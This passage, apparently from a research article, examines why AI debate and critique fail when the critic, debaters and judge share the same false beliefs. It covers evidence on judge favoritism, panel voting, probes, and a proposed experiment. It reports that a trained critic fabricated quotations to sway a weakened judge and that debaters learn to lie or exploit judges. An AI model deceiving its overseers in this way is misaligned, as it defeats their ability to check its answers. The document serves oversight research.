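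If the critic misses 10 percent of wrong answers (m = 0.1) and the judge fails to recognize 20 percent of valid objections (j = 0.2), 28 percent of wrong answers get through. If all three models shared the false belief behind the answer, so that m rose to 0.7 and j to 0.6, 88 percent would get through. Even a judge that recognized every valid objection would only lower that to 70 percent, because the critic would still miss most of the mistakes.

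In the prime-counting game, for example, both agents might wrongly believe that 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, is prime. Alice's total would be one too high, but Bob would get the same total and have nothing to dispute. The judge could have tested 561 in seconds, but neither agent would have raised it.

A zero-sum reward gives a debater a reason to attack every claim, even one it believes, and an experimenter can assign it the opposite answer, but a motive to object doesn't help it find the mistake. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that lying requires believing that a statement is false. A debater that sincerely believes a wrong answer can argue for it as effectively as an opponent argues for the right one. If debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, as the title says, assigning opposite answers to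 two agents with the same false belief would give the wrong side an advantage.

The experiments with critics fit this concern. When the critics studied by Elasky and colleagues were wrong, they had usually endorsed a bad solution rather than invented a flaw in a good one. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's score ended within 3 points of the critic's. The judge therefore seems to have picked up the critic's blind spots along with its ability. However, these critics were not trained to win and could agree with the solver without penalty.

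Kenton and colleagues trained their critic to win, but their results don't show that it can find mistakes it shares with the solver. In a separate test, the critic learned to classify solutions accurately when they trained it on correct labels, so it could already learn to recognize many of the errors. The solver and critic were the same model with different instructions, and they did not report separate results for problems where both roles had the same false belief.

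A critic is better judged by how often it catches the solver's particular mistakes than by its company or model family. A critic from another company should help if it has different beliefs, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Among the pairs that Gorbett and colleagues studied, choosing models from different families barely reduced how often both accepted the same false claim. A critic from the same family can also be useful. All five of Elasky and colleagues' pairings used a debater and a judge from one family, and debate still helped in three of them.

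### When the judge shares the belief

Even if a debater raises the right objection, a judge who already believes the false claim may find the objection implausible. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using 100 pairs of statements about scientific and technological developments. For example, a judge who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to believe that US policy on them in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, not an existing market. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and the researchers instructed some model judges to hold the wrong general view.

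Among judges with that instruction, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13 to 8 percent and GPT-5.2's from 17 to 6 percent, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4 to 20 percent. These judges mostly rejected the correct answer even though a stronger model presented it. The result may exaggerate the problem, because the prompt included instructions both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough.

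Judges without an assigned view started out mostly right. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent but lowered a small Gemma model's from 72 to 48 percent. Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

Irving and colleagues intended the judge to be a person, who may not share the models' errors. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy left it near 50 percent. About half of the participants started with the wrong general view, so debate seems able to correct people where it failed to correct several models. But each question had two possible answers and only about 90 people judged a debate under this condition, so 57.6 percent is not clearly better than guessing. People's errors also aren't fully independent of the models' errors, because the models learned many popular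 misconceptions from human writing. Irving and colleagues worried that no argument would persuade a judge who already believed a debater's false opening statement.

A debater may be able to show the judge evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, like the pixels in the digit game, which the players could choose but not fake. This only works if the judge checks the evidence. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its reasoning, the critic learned to fabricate direct quotes, and the judge was easily swayed. Real quotations are safer, but a debater has to look for a passage that contradicts its own belief before quoting it.

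**A judge from another family.** Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that this may not be enough, because models favor answers from any model that resembles them. Their measure of resemblance starts with how often two models would choose the same option on multiple-choice questions. If p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the models give to option o, the observed agreement on a question is the sum of p₁(o)p₂(o) over all the options, and the researchers average this over the questions. They then subtract the agreement expected by chance. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and each question has k options, this is:

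chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.8 on questions with four options. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. If the observed agreement is 0.75, the similarity is 0.28. Independent models would score 0 regardless of their accuracy. Unlike a simple count of shared failures, the measure treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

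Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer thousands of questions in their own words, and nine judge models marked the answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct but only 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet Llama 3.1 70B had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51 percent compared with 41 percent for Qwen2.5 7B.

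Shared false beliefs could explain the favoritism even if the judges had no preference for a familiar style. A judge that relies on its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer it would have given itself, so it will give higher marks to models that share its false beliefs. The experiment didn't separate this from other kinds of favoritism, and it didn't include debate, where an opponent could have pointed out the mistake.

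The researchers also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar. They were only slightly more similar on hard questions than on easy ones, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend. If the trend continues, newer judges will catch more ordinary mistakes, but the mistakes they miss will more often be ones they share with the model they are checking.

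### Panels of judges

A panel of judges could outvote one judge's false belief, but not a false belief that most of them share. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors of judges in single-model panels. At a correlation of 0.7, nine votes are equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than independent judges would have.

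Carro and colleagues instructed a narrow majority of the judges in each panel to hold either the correct or the wrong general view. In panels made up only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, neither voting nor discussion clearly improved accuracy, and seven judges did no better than three. Requiring a consensus lowered accuracy, which fell from 93 to 82 percent during the discussion when two of the three judges had started with the correct view.

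Discussion also gave the majority more influence, whether or not it was right. In three-judge panels without a consensus rule, judges in the minority changed their answer 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for those in the majority. Minority judges assigned the correct view gave up a correct answer 26 percent of the time, while those assigned the wrong view adopted a correct answer 18 percent of the time.

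Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of different models from 58 to 64 percent, while panels of seven copies of one model fell from 51 to 48 percent, a drop that could be chance. Each judge in the mixed panels also had a different persona, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models alone. When human judges' votes were weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 46 percent before the debate to 65 percent after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterward did not raise accuracy further.

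### When debaters stop disagreeing

Debaters may also stop opposing each other. Assigned opponents often drift toward agreement in free conversation, as the two copies of Gemini did when they debated marijuana. Carro and colleagues expected the same problem because developers train models to be truthful, which might lead two debaters to make the same point in different words. So they required each debater to argue consistently for its side.

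Irving and colleagues described how honesty could break down during debate training. Once both agents learn to be honest, they have no lies to expose and lose the ability to expose them. One agent then starts lying again and wins for a while. Rewarding both agents for honesty would make things worse, since nobody can measure honesty directly and the agents could tell consistent lies together. Irving and colleagues therefore kept the game zero-sum.

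In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the critic often conceded early in training that the solver was right, but by the end it rarely did. After training, it behaved the same way whether it was instructed to confirm correct solutions or to attack every solution, because only attacks earned a reward. The researchers also had solvers and critics from different stages of training play each other and saw no clear cycle of learning and forgetting. When they allowed debates to end in a draw, the results were no better than without a critic.

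But a critic that consistently opposes the solver doesn't always give useful criticism. The trained critic pointed out real gaps in the solver's reasoning, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every debate, even when the solver was right. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, though it left less room to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

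### Looking inside the models

If two models give the same wrong answer, the internal activity of one might still show signs of uncertainty. To test this, Gorbett and colleagues asked their 15 models, which had between 1.7 and 405 billion parameters, whether claims from five data sets were true. They compared the models' yes-or-no answers with the outputs of probes, which are classifiers that read each model's internal activity. For both methods, they measured false agreement, the share of false claims accepted as true for both models in a pair.

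The models said yes too readily, so the researchers adjusted the threshold for the text answers until it accepted as many claims as the probes did. False agreement was then 13.3 percent for the text answers and 9.1 percent for the probes. The table splits each rate into the part expected from two models with unrelated errors and the part added by correlation between their errors.

| Share of false claims that both models accept | Text answers | Probes |
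|---|---|---|
| Expected if errors were unrelated | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Total | 13.3% | 9.1% |

Nearly all the improvement is in the first row. The probes made fewer mistakes, so they made fewer in common, but their errors were about as correlated as those of the text answers (0.28 and 0.25). Looking inside the models therefore made the judges more accurate but not more independent. The comparison favors the probes because they learned from correct labels, while the text answers came from untrained prompts.

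Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They asked models about each claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both reject the true statement and accept the false one, their answers look the same as correct agreement. The researchers proved that no analysis of unlabeled verdicts can distinguish this consistent error from correct agreement without further assumptions. Depending on the data set, the method caught 30 to 78 percent of the false agreement between text answers. It is least useful against a false belief that both models hold consistently, which is what a shared prior would produce.

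### An experiment on shared blind spots

Most of the evidence for debate comes from tests in which the debaters have read a passage that the judge hasn't. The judge starts near chance because it lacks information, not because it has a false belief, and at least one debater has the right answer and can support it from the passage. These tests show that debate can pass information to a judge, but a protocol could do perfectly on them and still fail whenever the judge and both debaters had learned the same mistake. Carro and colleagues came closer to testing that case by giving the judge a false belief, but their debaters probably had the facts right.

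A direct test would vary the beliefs of the debaters and the judge separately. Researchers could invent a metal alloy and write two sets of documents about it, one giving its true melting point in the invented world and the other a false one. They would train some copies of a model on each set, then check that the copies gave the intended answer when asked alone. Every debater would have access to a file of raw measurements proving the true value, so a debater that checked it could find the mistake and show it to the judge.

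| Debaters believe | Judge believes | What the condition tests |
|---|---|---|
| The true value | The true value | How often a critic attacks a correct claim |
| The true value | The false value | Whether debate can correct a mistaken judge |
| The false value | The true value | Whether a judge can resist two mistaken debaters |
| The false value | The false value | Whether debate can expose a blind spot that everyone shares |

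The researchers would mainly measure how often a debater disputes the false value and how often the judge accepts it. They would compare the judge's acceptance rate with that of a judge who hears no debate. Detecting a drop in the dispute rate from 45 to 30 percent would take about 160 invented facts in each condition.

Researchers could then add the proposed remedies one at a time: a critic trained with a zero-sum reward, a critic or judge from another model family, and human judges who had read the same false documents. They should test the model from the other family both with and without the false documents. If it helps only when it never learned the mistake, the result would show that different beliefs help, but not that models from different families have different beliefs.

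Beliefs planted this way may be easier to dislodge than those learned in pretraining. A second set of questions should therefore use real mistakes that the debaters and judge all make when asked alone. The correct answers should come from a source such as a proof checker or a new measurement. The researchers would need to choose the questions using one batch of answers and confirm the mistakes with another, since some errors in the first batch would be random.

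If zero-sum training is enough to overcome a shared prior, a trained critic should open the file and dispute the false value about as often when it shares the solver's belief as when it doesn't. If it disputes the value less often when it shares the belief, given the same evidence and reward, the shared prior is stopping it.
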